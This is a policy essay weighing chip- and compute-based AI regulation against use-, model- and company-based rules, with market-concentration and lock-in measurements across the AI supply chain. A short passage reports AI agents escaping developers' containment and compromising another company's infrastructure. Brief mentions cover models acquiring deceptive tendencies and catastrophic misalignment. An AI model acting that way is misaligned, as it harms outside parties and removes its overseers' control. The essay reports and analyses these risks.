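Electricity figures show how new capacity might find new uses. IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that data centres used 17% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, and that AI-focused sites used 50% more. Developers are making each task more energy-efficient, but they are also offering services that need far more energy. Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* lists video generation, models that reason at length, and agents, which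 are AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the capacity to run agents had grown 4.6 times in a year. Far fewer people could have used agents without the added chips, but the estimate doesn't show whether the chips attracted new users or were installed to meet existing demand.

Other evidence suggests that demand for AI capacity is not circular in the way Collingridge described. In his example the surplus came first and consumers adjusted to it, whereas AI companies have been short of capacity. S&P Global's *Hyperscaler earnings quarterly* (2026) found in March that demand exceeded supply at Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft, although analysts could not yet link the investment to appreciable returns. By July, 金融界 reported, cloud revenue was growing faster at all three, and the buyers included ordinary businesses as well as AI developers.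 Some of the demand is circular in another way, since it includes the cloud companies' own use and purchases by AI developers that depend on new investment.

The fit is closer for the power industry. The IEA's annual *World Energy Outlook*, published in November 2026, projected that data centres would use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, about double the present level (Euronews, *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns*, 2026; Kitson, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, 2026). In some of the main growth markets, the planned sites would need more power than everyone there now uses at peak times. Developers may not build them all, but utilities have to decide now whether to build power stations and lines that will last for decades. If they build for the full forecast and some data centres are never built, they will have spare capacity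 to sell and a reason to attract more data centres.

So forecasting in the data-centre boom follows the pattern of a hedging circle, but so far there is no surplus capacity for demand to adjust to. A glut would be a better test. If prices fell and companies then invented uses for the unused machines, Collingridge's account would fit well. If the machines stayed idle and construction stopped, the boom would look more like ordinary overinvestment, and policymakers would find chips and data centres less locked in than they now appear.

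### How bottlenecks become political power

Companies that control a bottleneck have a reason to resist regulation, because they have money and contracts at stake, and their large profits give them the means. Akimitsu draws on the economist Luigi Zingales, who argues that market power and political power reinforce each other, because a dominant firm can afford to influence the rules and has more to lose if they change. Akimitsu also cites work by Acemoglu and Robinson on how elites can spend money on informal influence to weaken reforms that formally reduce their power. Neither theory is about AI or shows that chip companies always succeed in resisting regulation.

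In 2025 Congress considered the GAIN AI Act, which would have required American chipmakers to serve domestic buyers before exporting advanced chips to China and certain other countries. Nvidia campaigned against it, and in December Congress left it out of the annual defence bill. Yet Microsoft, one of Nvidia's largest customers, had supported the measure. Companies that sell a scarce input and companies that buy it often want different things, so a government may win support for a rule from the companies that the rule would favour.

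Influence also comes from expertise. Genus and Stirling describe Collingridge's worry about "dogmatism", in which the interests behind an entrenched technology escape criticism because the experts who could judge it work for large organisations or government. He thought such experts tend to be too optimistic and too technical. Most of the people who best understand how to put a licensing lock on an AI chip work for companies that would prefer to sell chips without one. A regulator could hire some of them, but would still depend on the manufacturers for much of the evidence about cost and feasibility.

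### Rivalry and bottlenecks in foreign hands

Competition can narrow choices even without lobbying. Collingridge argued that when firms, countries or regional blocs compete over a technology they already see as the future, they improve it along its existing path and stop exploring alternatives. American and Chinese leaders who judge national strength by the number of chips and the quality of the best model will see a pause as losing ground. Carlsmith's calculation, described earlier, offers a way out, but only if both accept that the danger is real and can check what the other side is doing.

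A government may also come to value a bottleneck as a weapon against its rivals. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained how in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). Global networks such as banking and the internet tend to grow around a few hubs, because newcomers gain most by joining the best-connected hub. A state with legal authority over a hub, and domestic institutions able to use that authority, can watch what passes through (the "panopticon effect") and cut opponents off (the "chokepoint effect"). Their examples include SWIFT, the Belgian-based messaging service for banks. The United States obtained records from SWIFT after the September 2001 attacks, and SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks in 2012 under American and European pressure.

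Compute governance would use both effects. A registry of chip sales provides information, and a licensing rule lets a government refuse supply. In that respect, Farrell and Newman's account supports the case for acting upstream. But a hub provides leverage only while others depend on it. A government that wants to keep rivals dependent on American chips has a reason to help Nvidia sell more of them, and will hesitate to impose a rule that might send customers elsewhere. It can be very good at denying chips to an opponent and still be reluctant to restrain its own companies.

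Other states can also use bottlenecks as leverage. Akimitsu finds that concentration is modest among models and cloud services and rises steeply towards equipment and minerals, where many of the bottlenecks are under foreign or state control. An American competition authority can challenge a merger between cloud companies, but it can't break up ASML in the Netherlands or a foreign mineral industry. The threat of retaliation also makes it riskier for each side to use the bottlenecks it controls. In December 2024, the day after Washington tightened its chip controls, China banned exports of gallium, a metal used in some semiconductors, to the United States. It suspended the ban about a year later.

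Akimitsu adds that such inputs usually make up so little of a final product's cost that a higher price barely affects buyers, and only losing the supply does real harm. A small tax on gallium would therefore not slow AI development, but an embargo might stop production of chips that have nothing to do with AI. This reasoning is weaker for AI chips, because servers make up much of a data centre's cost and a seller can refuse one buyer while serving the rest.

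Governments could respond with industrial policy. Akimitsu is fairly hopeful about this, because the concentration in minerals depends mostly on where countries have built refineries, not on where the ore lies. Gallium, for example, is a trace by-product of common aluminium ores. But success would make it harder to steer AI through its bottlenecks, because more refineries and chip factories mean more suppliers to watch and more workers, investors and regions that depend on continued growth. Collingridge advised governments against propping up favoured technologies with subsidies and tax allowances, since this makes the alternatives harder to keep alive.

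### Conditions on an industry that nobody will close

Supporters of acting upstream can accept nearly all of this and still reply that sunk cost protects an industry from being abandoned but not from being regulated. Nuclear power stations have all of Collingridge's marks, and inspectors supervise them closely. Sunk cost can even give a regulator more bargaining power. Economists who studied foreign-owned mines and oilfields called this the "obsolescing bargain". Before a company invests, it can threaten to go elsewhere, but once it has dug the mine, the host government can demand more. A finished data centre can't move either. Even with new inspection and reporting duties, its owner will do better to keep running it as long as the income exceeds the running costs.

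The reply works well for conditions that let the machines keep earning money. Reporting large training runs, checking customers' identities and guarding model files cost little compared with a budget of $200 billion a year. The reply may also work for some limits on training. Larsen and Dean's proposed cap would shift computing power from developing new models to serving customers, so the chips would stay in use and cloud companies could still rent them out. The reply is again weakest for OpenAI and Anthropic, because their investors are paying partly for the promise of better models.

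The obsolescing bargain works less well for measures that would leave expensive hardware idle or cancel orders. Companies whose free cash flow is already negative have little room to absorb a fall in revenue, and a government that caused a default might have to deal with the lenders as well. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose, which would move nearly all AI chips into monitored sites and forbid the largest training runs, would meet all of this resistance. The bargain also applies only within a country's borders. A company that dislikes the conditions on its present data centre can build the next one in another country, unless the governments there impose the same conditions or chip suppliers refuse to ship.

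A government therefore has the most leverage if it attaches its conditions before a company has signed contracts, while the company still needs a building permit, a grid connection or an export licence. Long queues for grid connections strengthen the authorities' position because developers badly want to be connected. Because chip sales are growing rapidly, requirements built into new chips would soon cover most of the world's AI compute. But cloud companies order well ahead, and the chips and servers that Alphabet has already promised to buy will follow whatever design the manufacturer is using, unless a government changes the requirements in time and settles who pays for altering the order.

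## The case for regulating uses and companies instead

A government that can attach conditions to chips and data centres still has to decide whether it should. Many of AI's harms depend on facts that nobody at a chip factory or data centre knows. For example, the same model can write an honest sales email and a fraudulent one, and the difference is the sender's intent.

Generalising from cases like this, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) argue in *Mapping AI Policy* that measures are blunter the further upstream they act. A platform can ban political advertisements made with its AI tools and leave other political speech alone, while a chipmaker cannot tell the two apart. Upstream measures suit harms that anyone can recognise without knowing the circumstances, such as producing child sexual abuse material. Curl and Rozenshtein think such harms are rare, because most dangerous capabilities also have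 good uses.

### Uses, models and companies

Laws on AI products and their makers can attach duties to uses, models or companies. Use-based regulation covers specific purposes, such as screening job applicants or approving loans. The duties fall largely on the organisation that uses AI for that purpose, whatever model it uses.

Model-based regulation imposes duties on the developers of models with a specified property, nearly always the amount of compute used in training. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

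Entity-based regulation imposes duties on a company because of a feature of the company itself, such as how much it spends on AI research. The duties can cover anything relevant the company does, including how it vets staff and protects its secrets.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, have made the fullest argument for regulating AI near the point of use. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society while people stayed in control of them. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products and adopting those products. They argue that benefits and harms come mainly from deployment, so rapid progress in a laboratory need not mean rapid change outside it.

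Adoption takes time because people have to change how they work. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, until owners redesigned their buildings and production lines around it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. A tool for predicting sepsis seemed accurate in its developer's tests, then missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor expect such failures, and existing safety regulation, to keep holding back risky uses.

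Those usage figures are more than two years old. Winter and Bullock describe heavy use of AI to write code at some leading developers, which suggests that software firms have moved faster than hospitals.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that developers can build enough safety into a model. A fraudster might ask it to summarise someone's public posts and later to draft a friendly message, and neither request is malicious by itself. The fraudster's own software combines the steps, and the model has no access to that context. Email filters, secure browsers and staff training work against the fraud whether a person or a model wrote the message.

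Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want governments to put resilience first, meaning society's capacity to limit the damage when something goes wrong. The alternative, nonproliferation, limits who can obtain powerful AI through export controls, licences or bans on open-weight models. If a leak or a cheaper training method defeats those limits, a society that relied on them has few other defences. The limits would also leave more businesses dependent on the same few models, so a single flaw could expose them all. Narayanan and Kapoor also object on principle, arguing that a liberal state should not restrict freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

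Kapoor and Narayanan refined the argument in May 2026, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. The writer Derek Thompson had accepted their account of AI's slow effect on jobs but not their view of its dangers. They replied that their case on misuse depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more. It never depended on slow adoption, since an attacker does not have to reorganise a company before doing harm. Earlier automated tools for finding software flaws mostly helped defenders, who had better access to their own systems. But Kapoor and Narayanan think AI puts poorly defended schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk. They consider American export controls on chips modest but unable to keep dangerous capabilities scarce, because publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best.

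Resilience is hard to put into practice, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge, because it needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies. The American government has done little of it. Restricting a few companies may take only a presidential order. An official who doubts that the government will ever strengthen thousands of hospitals has a reason to restrict those companies instead, even if resilience would work better in principle.

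### Compute as a proxy for risk

Critics also argue that rules based on training compute measure the wrong thing. The best-known version of this criticism is Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). The American and European rules included no justification for their thresholds of 10^26 and 10^25 FLOP, respectively, and no model then in use met the American one. Better data and training methods were also letting small models overtake large ones. Aya 23 8B, for example, outperformed BLOOM 176B with only 4.5% as many parameters. Hooker added that researchers had a poor record of predicting which abilities would appear at which scale.

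The comparison of small and large models is weaker evidence than it looks. Training compute depends on data as well as the number of parameters, so a small model trained on a lot of data may use more compute than its size suggests. A new model that beats an older, larger one shows that methods have improved, but among models built with the same methods, more compute may still bring more ability.

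In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) answered Hooker directly. They agree that compute is a crude proxy for risk and would use it only as a first filter. Tests of what a model can do are more informative, but nobody can run them until the model exists, whereas a developer can estimate compute before training starts. On this view, regulators should examine models above the compute threshold and base developers' obligations on the results.

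A compute threshold still fails as a filter if dangerous models fall below it. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. A model pre-trained with 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American threshold, might then perform like one trained with 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. They nevertheless recommended counting only pre-training, partly because the later stages usually needed only about 1% as much compute. That reason had weakened by 2025, when industry observers put the later stages at 10% to 20% of the total, as Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) report in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. Developers were also improving results by letting models compute for longer when answering.

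A fixed threshold can also catch too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 165 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 will exceed 10^26. Hooker proposed a threshold that moves with each year's models, combined with other measures of risk. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British regulation, suggests covering any model within a factor of ten of the largest yet trained. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) counts a system as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best. A moving threshold keeps the regulator's workload manageable, but a model that can help someone make a pathogen stays just as dangerous after better models overtake it. A regulator concerned with that risk would also need a fixed threshold.

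This criticism matters more for some upstream proposals than for others. A crude measure is good enough for a duty to report large training runs, because the developer of a harmless model only has to do extra paperwork and testing. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would make it illegal simply to exceed a set number of FLOP. Heim and Koessler accept precautionary limits based on compute only if regulators can lift them once they prove unnecessary. The criticism applies less to rules about who may buy chips, since they don't require an estimate of how dangerous a particular model is.

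### Regulating the companies at the frontier

Ball and Ramakrishnan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, criticize both model-based and use-based rules. A law that depends on training compute has to specify whether the total includes compute used to generate artificial training data or to repeat part of a run that crashed. It also has to specify whether it covers a cheaper successor designed by a regulated model. Companies could exploit these definitions to stay just below the threshold.

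European regulators have had a similar difficulty with incident reports. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* suggests this may be partly because the scope of the reporting duty is unclear.

Rules about models also do not cover dangers that arise elsewhere in a company. A foreign government might steal a powerful training method, or an employee might sabotage the systems that monitor safety.

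Ball and Ramakrishnan's main example of use-based regulation is HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators considered until March 2025. It required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that could materially affect a consumer's access to services or jobs, and it counted small steps towards a decision as decisions. A company that advertised a job on social media might therefore have had to assess the algorithm that chose who saw the advertisement. Ball and Ramakrishnan fear that such duties would leave decisions about AI to senior managers and discourage the experiments through which a business learns to use it. Users also can do little to detect or correct a tendency to deceive that a model acquired in training.

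Narayanan and Kapoor share some of these worries. They want regulators to focus on how AI is used, but warn against labelling a whole field such as insurance "high-risk", because software that reads scanned documents is far less dangerous than software that decides claims.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate large developers as companies. Their sample law covers any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on general-purpose AI research and development. They compare AI with banking, where products change constantly and a failure inside the firm can suddenly make a safe product risky. Product-by-product approval suits medicines better, because what a drug's maker does later rarely makes the drug more dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not settle on specific duties, which could range from regular disclosure to inspection as intensive as that of nuclear power stations. A developer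 might, for example, report every few months on dangerous abilities it had found in any of its systems, so nobody would have to decide what counts as a new model.

A company could try to stay below a spending threshold by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. But banking and labour law already have ways to treat related firms as one, and the trick would be obvious because so few companies work at the frontier. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) warns that company thresholds may also cover large firms in other industries that are only trying out AI. Counting only spending on general-purpose AI would exclude most of them, though companies could then argue about which spending qualifies. A harder problem would arise if cheap models from small developers became dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that for the risks from systems behind the frontier, "we do not have any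 very good answer".

Although they reject training compute as the main trigger, their proposal targets a concentrated layer. They count five to ten American firms at the frontier, and a high enough training threshold would catch many of the same firms. They suggest that the trigger could even be a company's spending on compute. The difference is that the duties would cover the company's products and internal systems as well as its training runs. Someone who favours chip controls could also support this, since Lifland's proposed audits of how developers divide their compute would already impose a duty on companies.

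Supporters of entity-based regulation do not have to regard AI as a normal technology either. Ball, for example, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that the chance of superintelligence within 20 years was at least 80%.

### Harms that leave no time for correction

Correcting AI at the point of use works only if society can survive the first mistakes and learn from them. Curl and Rozenshtein think prevention is more valuable when a harm is irreversible or very fast, such as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Penalties also do little against foreign governments or anonymous criminals whom the courts cannot reach. In those cases, regulators can still control chips and cloud services.

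Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, add that many products rely on the same few models, so a defect in one model can cause trouble in every product built on it. Their comparison of AI with a pandemic restates Collingridge's dilemma, because closing borders helps most at the start, when officials know least.

Harm can also begin before a customer uses a model. According to LawAI (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute all disclosed serious failures to contain AI agents in summer 2026. In one case, OpenAI's agents compromised another company's infrastructure. A rule about customers' uses would not cover agents that a developer runs itself, but a rule about the developer's procedures could.

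Narayanan and Kapoor respond to the most alarming scenarios. Someone who gets a pathogen design from a model still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, so companies that make DNA to order can screen orders, whoever or whatever designed the sequence. They also expect organisations to test AI on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones, and to notice if it pursues the wrong goal. They call the risk of catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system causes disaster by acting against its developer's or user's intentions, "speculative" because researchers do not yet know whether it is zero. The containment failures weaken this view somewhat, since agents did damage outside the company while their developer was still responsible for confining them.

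Part of the remaining disagreement is about how easily society can change AI that people already use. After the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden market plunge in which automated trading probably played a part, new curbs such as circuit breakers limited the danger. But Narayanan and Kapoor concede that regulators have been slow to act on social media, where it is hard to trace a harm to a particular product. They expect some uses of AI to resemble transport, where the cause of an accident is usually clear, and others to resemble social media. The more uses resemble social media, the less a government can rely on correcting mistakes later.

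The two sides also disagree about how severe the worst harms could be. In *Locked Down*, Leicht observes that the dangerous models so far have been closed and held by safety-conscious organisations, and that the risks of wider access have yet to appear. Leicht expects them to appear once less careful developers and people with bad intentions have comparable models. If public models are only months behind, as Kapoor and Narayanan say, those risks will soon test society's resilience.

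The dispute has immediate consequences for open-weight models. Narayanan and Kapoor cautiously favour releasing them, because defenders everywhere could use them and no single company would dominate. They accept that releasing them could also make a superintelligent system harder to control, and they doubt compromise can resolve the conflict. But they hope for agreement on disclosure by developers, early warning systems and more technical expertise in government, which Winter and Bullock also want.

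## How to measure entrenchment layer by layer

Both sides of the argument about lock-in rely mostly on examples, such as the price of a lithography machine or a bank's attachment to its chatbot. A proper comparison needs measures that apply to every layer. Researchers have made the most progress in measuring concentration, which depends on the number and relative size of a layer's suppliers. But concentration is only loosely related to how hard a layer is to change.

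### A score for concentration

The usual measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI). To calculate it, take each supplier's percentage share of the market, square it, and add up the squares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and a market of many tiny firms scores close to zero. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2024) gives the example of four firms with shares of 30%, 30%, 20% and 20%, which score 900 + 900 + 400 + 400 = 2,600. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so if one of the four had 70% and the others 10% each, the score would double to 5,200.

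Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. The market in the example is equivalent to 3.8 equal firms and the lopsided version to 1.9, although both have four sellers. American competition agencies call a market highly concentrated when its score is above 1,800, or about 5.6 equal firms. They use the index mainly to judge mergers, and presume that a merger that raises the score by more than 100 points in such a market is likely to increase market power.

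### Concentration across the AI stack

In August 2026 Akimitsu scored most of the AI stack on this scale, using official statistics, market research and industry bodies' figures, and published the code and sources. Many sources report small suppliers as one group. Akimitsu counted these groups in the market total but did not square their shares, so each score is a minimum. For example, TSMC does about 90% of advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into a working AI chip. TSMC's share alone gives a score of 90² = 8,100, and the most the score could be is 8,200, if a single rival did all the rest.

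| Layer or step | Leading share | HHI | Equivalent number of equal suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | 19% (top provider) | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 63% (top three) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip-design software | 74% (top three) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (top firm) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 | 1 |
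| Gallium production | 99% (China) | 9,804 | 1 |

For AI chips themselves, Akimitsu gives only one company's share, 86%, and no index. By the same method, that share alone would give a score of at least 7,396. Narechania, in *The AI Technology Stack*, likewise puts Nvidia's share at more than 80%. Electricity has no score either, because the obstacle there is the wait for a grid connection, about five years for a typical new American power plant.

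Akimitsu grades the evidence behind each figure. "Measured" figures come from a primary count or official statistics, and "derived" ones are calculated from measured figures. "Modeled" figures are documented estimates with stated assumptions. A "proxy" stands in for something nobody has counted directly, as cloud companies' revenue does for the computing power they have installed. The figures for minerals are the best measured. Several chip figures are analysts' estimates, and the score for model use is a proxy.

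How steeply the scores rise towards chips and minerals depends partly on how broadly each market is defined. Each chip market is a single manufacturing step, while the cloud market is broad. Akimitsu defends the narrow chip markets because a chipmaker cannot replace one of these steps with anything else. The broad cloud market lowers the score at the downstream end, which makes the gradient look larger, not smaller as Akimitsu says. The table also mixes companies with countries, since the gallium score treats all of China as one producer.

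Even so, the gap between lithography and cloud is too wide for boundaries alone to explain. A high score may still be open to change, particularly in minerals, where it reflects who has built refineries. China holds 32% of the world's graphite reserves but processes 93% of the world's graphite, so the index rises from 1,833 for reserves to 8,649 for processing.

### Four scores for the model layer

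Akimitsu's score for models comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to many developers' models. On 20 July 2026, the largest provider had 19% of the traffic and no other reached 16%. But Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, estimated that OpenRouter handled just under 1% of the market for running language models. Its customers are also unusual because they chose a service that makes changing models easy.

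OpenRouter's figures can also change quickly. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, calculates that closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI had 62% of the traffic in one week of January 2026 and 23% in one week of July. Their share fell even though their use nearly tripled, because total traffic grew almost eightfold. An index from January might have given quite a different picture of the same layer.

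Other data give higher scores. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, puts the index for the sale of model services at 4,558 in early 2023 and 2,086 in early 2026, as OpenAI's share fell from 65% to 34%. Du calls the market moderately concentrated, but this relies on an old threshold of 2,500 that American agencies have lowered, and the market is still highly concentrated under the current one. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) reports that Anthropic received 40% of companies' spending on language models in 2025, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Those three shares alone give a score of 2,770, almost twice the score for cloud.

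All three scores concern the sale of finished models. The number of frontier models each organisation releases is a closer measure of the ability to train them. Using these releases, Akimitsu reports an index of only about 490 for 2025, equivalent to 20 developers with equal shares. When Akimitsu groups developers by country, the index is 2,977 for 2023 and 5,539 for 2026. The 2026 figure is based on only 23 models released by July, so the size of the rise is uncertain. But in 2025, a complete year, Chinese organisations released 79 of 164 frontier models and American ones 68, and those two shares alone give an index of about 4,040.

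The national figures matter more to a government that wants to steer training, even though the many competing developers make the market look open to customers. In 2025, a rule enforced by both China and the United States would have covered the developers of nine in ten frontier models, while a rule in either country alone would have missed more than half.

### Why a concentrated layer need not be entrenched

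A market's concentration can be very different from its entrenchment. Hundreds of companies may make a country's plugs and wall sockets, which gives the market a low HHI, but changing the standard would mean replacing the sockets in every building. The market for a new kitchen gadget with only one maker has an HHI of 10,000 on the day the gadget goes on sale, even though nobody depends on it yet.

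Competition can even help to entrench a technology. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) draws on economists' work on switching costs, which give a firm power over its existing customers. Firms therefore tend to "invest then harvest", offering low prices to attract customers and charging more once leaving has become hard. During the first stage, a market may have many rivals and a low HHI while its customers become steadily more dependent.

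Akimitsu acknowledges that concentration can also be a poor guide to market power. A firm with a large share may be unable to raise its prices if newcomers can enter easily or its customers are powerful. For steering AI, the index is most useful for estimating how many companies a rule would have to reach. It does not measure how much would break if the rule changed those companies' products.

### How climate researchers measured lock-in

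Climate researchers have a similar problem with power stations and cars, which keep emitting carbon dioxide for years after someone buys them. They call this carbon lock-in. *Assessing carbon lock-in* (Erickson et al., 2015) breaks it down into four quantities that can be calculated for different technologies.

They began with the equipment's lifetime in years. Next they estimated "over-committed" emissions, in tonnes of carbon dioxide. These are the lifetime emissions of the equipment that the world would install between 2015 and 2030 if it continued on a high-carbon path, minus those on a path that limits warming to 2°C.

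One way to measure the financial barrier to change is to calculate how high a carbon price would have to be before replacing equipment early made sense. An owner who has already paid for a coal plant will keep it running as long as that costs less than building and running a replacement. The break-even carbon price makes the two costs equal.

Political and social resistance was the hardest to quantify. Erickson and colleagues assumed that it grows with a technology's market share, and compared that share on the two paths. Coal would supply 44% of electricity in 2030 on the high-carbon path and 23% on the other, a ratio of 1.9. They suggested that local studies could use more direct indicators, such as jobs or political donations.

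| Technology | Over-committed emissions (billion tonnes) | Carbon price needed for early replacement (per tonne) |
|---|---|---|
| Coal power plants | 200 | about $30 |
| Gas power plants | 25 | $20 |
| Petrol and diesel cars | 14 | over $1,000 |

Coal plants last 45 years on average and account for most of the excess emissions, so they come first by lifetime and scale. Cars wear out much sooner, but persuading owners to scrap them early would take a carbon price more than 30 times as high. The ranking depends on whether a government cares more about the size of the problem or the cost of undoing it. The results also depend on the scenarios and on assumptions about fuel prices and the future cost of alternatives.

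*Forecasting coal power plant retirement ages and lock-in with random forest regression* (Edianto, Trencher and colleagues, 2023) combines forecasts of when a country's coal units will close, coal's share of its electricity, and its total coal capacity into one index. The forecasts come from a statistical model trained on 1,697 generating units that had closed since 2010, which was then used to predict when 6,541 others would close. Age alone can mislead, as the forecasts for China show. Its coal units were only 12 years old on average, but the model predicted many early closures, partly because Chinese units had historically closed after about 20 years.

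AI researchers could copy the approach, but few large AI data centres have ever closed, so there is no comparable record from which to forecast. AI also lacks a single unit, like a tonne of carbon dioxide, for adding up the harm from a chip, a model and an application. *Synergistic impacts of low-carbon city pilot policy and information consumption pilot policy* notes that even climate research has no unified way to measure lock-in.

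### Seven indicators for AI

A fuller comparison of AI's layers could adapt the climate measures. Lifetime can stay the same. The cost of reversing a decision would replace the break-even carbon price, and several separate measures of how firmly customers and suppliers are tied to a layer would replace market share.

| Indicator | Unit | Possible data source |
|---|---|---|
| Switching cost | Dollars or staff-months to move one customer | Invoices, records of completed migrations |
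| Depth of dependence | Share of users' output lost if the layer stopped for a month | Business surveys, records of outages |
| Asset lifetime | Years in service | Company accounts, retirement records |
| Time to build a substitute | Years from decision to large-scale production | Construction permits, production dates |
| Persistence of market shares | Percentage points that change hands each year | Sales figures, spending surveys |
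| Reversal cost | Dollars lost by undoing an investment or rule | Contracts, write-offs, compensation claims |
| Actors a rule must bind | Organisations that account for 90% of the activity | Company registers, sales records |

Measured switching cost depends on what the customer is comparing. When someone continues a long conversation with a model, the provider can reuse a stored copy of the text it has already processed, and charges much less for it. *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (2026) tested the cost of taking the conversation elsewhere by sending identical conversations to a DeepSeek model that had a stored copy and a Qwen model that did not, with 20 rounds at each of three lengths. For the longest conversations, moving cost about 26 times as much as staying (2,529% more).

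But if neither provider had a stored copy, the Qwen model was 44% cheaper. The customer pays extra for losing the copy only once, because the new provider can then store its own. The experiment also leaves out most of what makes a business reluctant to move. Taboga lists the history and personal settings that users build up, the permissions they give to coding tools, and the connections to other software. These obstacles don't always keep customers from leaving. The start-up Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Anthropic's Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

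Researchers can also infer switching costs from how customers respond to prices, but two studies disagree widely. *State of AI* (2026) compares models on OpenRouter and finds that a 10% lower price is associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use, which suggests very loyal customers. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a 10% price cut raises use by slightly more than 10% in the short run. Differences in quality may hide much of the effect of price in *State of AI*, because more expensive models are often better.

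The persistence of market shares is similarly ambiguous. According to *The Multi-Lab Enterprise*, Anthropic's share of companies' spending on language models rose from 12% in 2023 to 40% in 2025, and Google's from 7% to 21%. OpenAI's fell from 50% to 27%, and the combined share of all other developers from 31% to 12%. In total, 42 percentage points changed hands in two years, which is rare in a market with entrenched suppliers.

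Yet only 11% of the companies' teams changed provider in a year, while 66% moved to a newer model from a supplier they already had. Newcomers could still gain share without taking customers away, because spending was growing quickly and companies tend to add suppliers without dropping the old ones. Individuals behave similarly. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) surveyed a tech-savvy sample of chat-assistant users and found that 82.4% used at least two assistants. It treats this as a sign of low switching costs, though someone who uses three assistants may be unwilling to give up any of them.

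The time needed to build a substitute depends on who is building. TSMC, already the leading chipmaker, needed about four and a half years for its first Arizona factory. A new company trying to make extreme-ultraviolet machines would need much longer. The earlier estimate that public models are at most a few months behind the best suggests a far shorter time for models, though matching an earlier leading model does not give a developer the means to train the next one.

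Reversal cost is the measure closest to what Collingridge meant by entrenchment, but it has the least data. Alphabet's lease commitments show how much money is at stake, but not how much the company would lose if a rule changed how it could use the buildings. A figure comparable to the break-even carbon price would be the charge per chip-hour at which a data centre's owner would be better off switching from hosting training runs to serving customers. That figure would still omit the political difficulty of making companies change.

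The easiest measure seems to be the number of actors a rule must bind. One company makes extreme-ultraviolet machines, three make high-bandwidth memory, and Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten American frontier developers. But this number can understate how hard a rule is to enforce. A rule about who may buy chips binds a few sellers, but officials must also watch the many buyers and resellers who might cheat.

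### Mapping who depends on whom

Market shares show how a layer's sales are divided, but not which companies would suffer if a supplier failed or changed its terms. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) tried to trace these dependencies in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, a study from November. They started with 36 model developers, searched Google month by month for news of their deals since November 2022, and used a language model to extract relationships from more than 13,000 documents. After removing duplicates and organisations that rarely appeared, they had 4,520 organisations and 37,472 relationships. They checked 50 relationships by hand and fully confirmed 45. They could no longer check the sources for four, and one had the wrong status.

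The map gives a rough measure of dependence. Cen and colleagues counted each supplier's customers and those customers' own customers. Counting only ties that supply goods or services, they found 1,017 organisations within two steps of Nvidia, 1,018 for Amazon and 852 for OpenAI. By this count, the leading chip and cloud companies are about equally hard to do without, and a leading developer is somewhat easier. However, each company has several lines of business, so Amazon's total covers more than its cloud. The count also gives every tie the same weight, whether the customer could leave tomorrow or would go bankrupt without the supplier.

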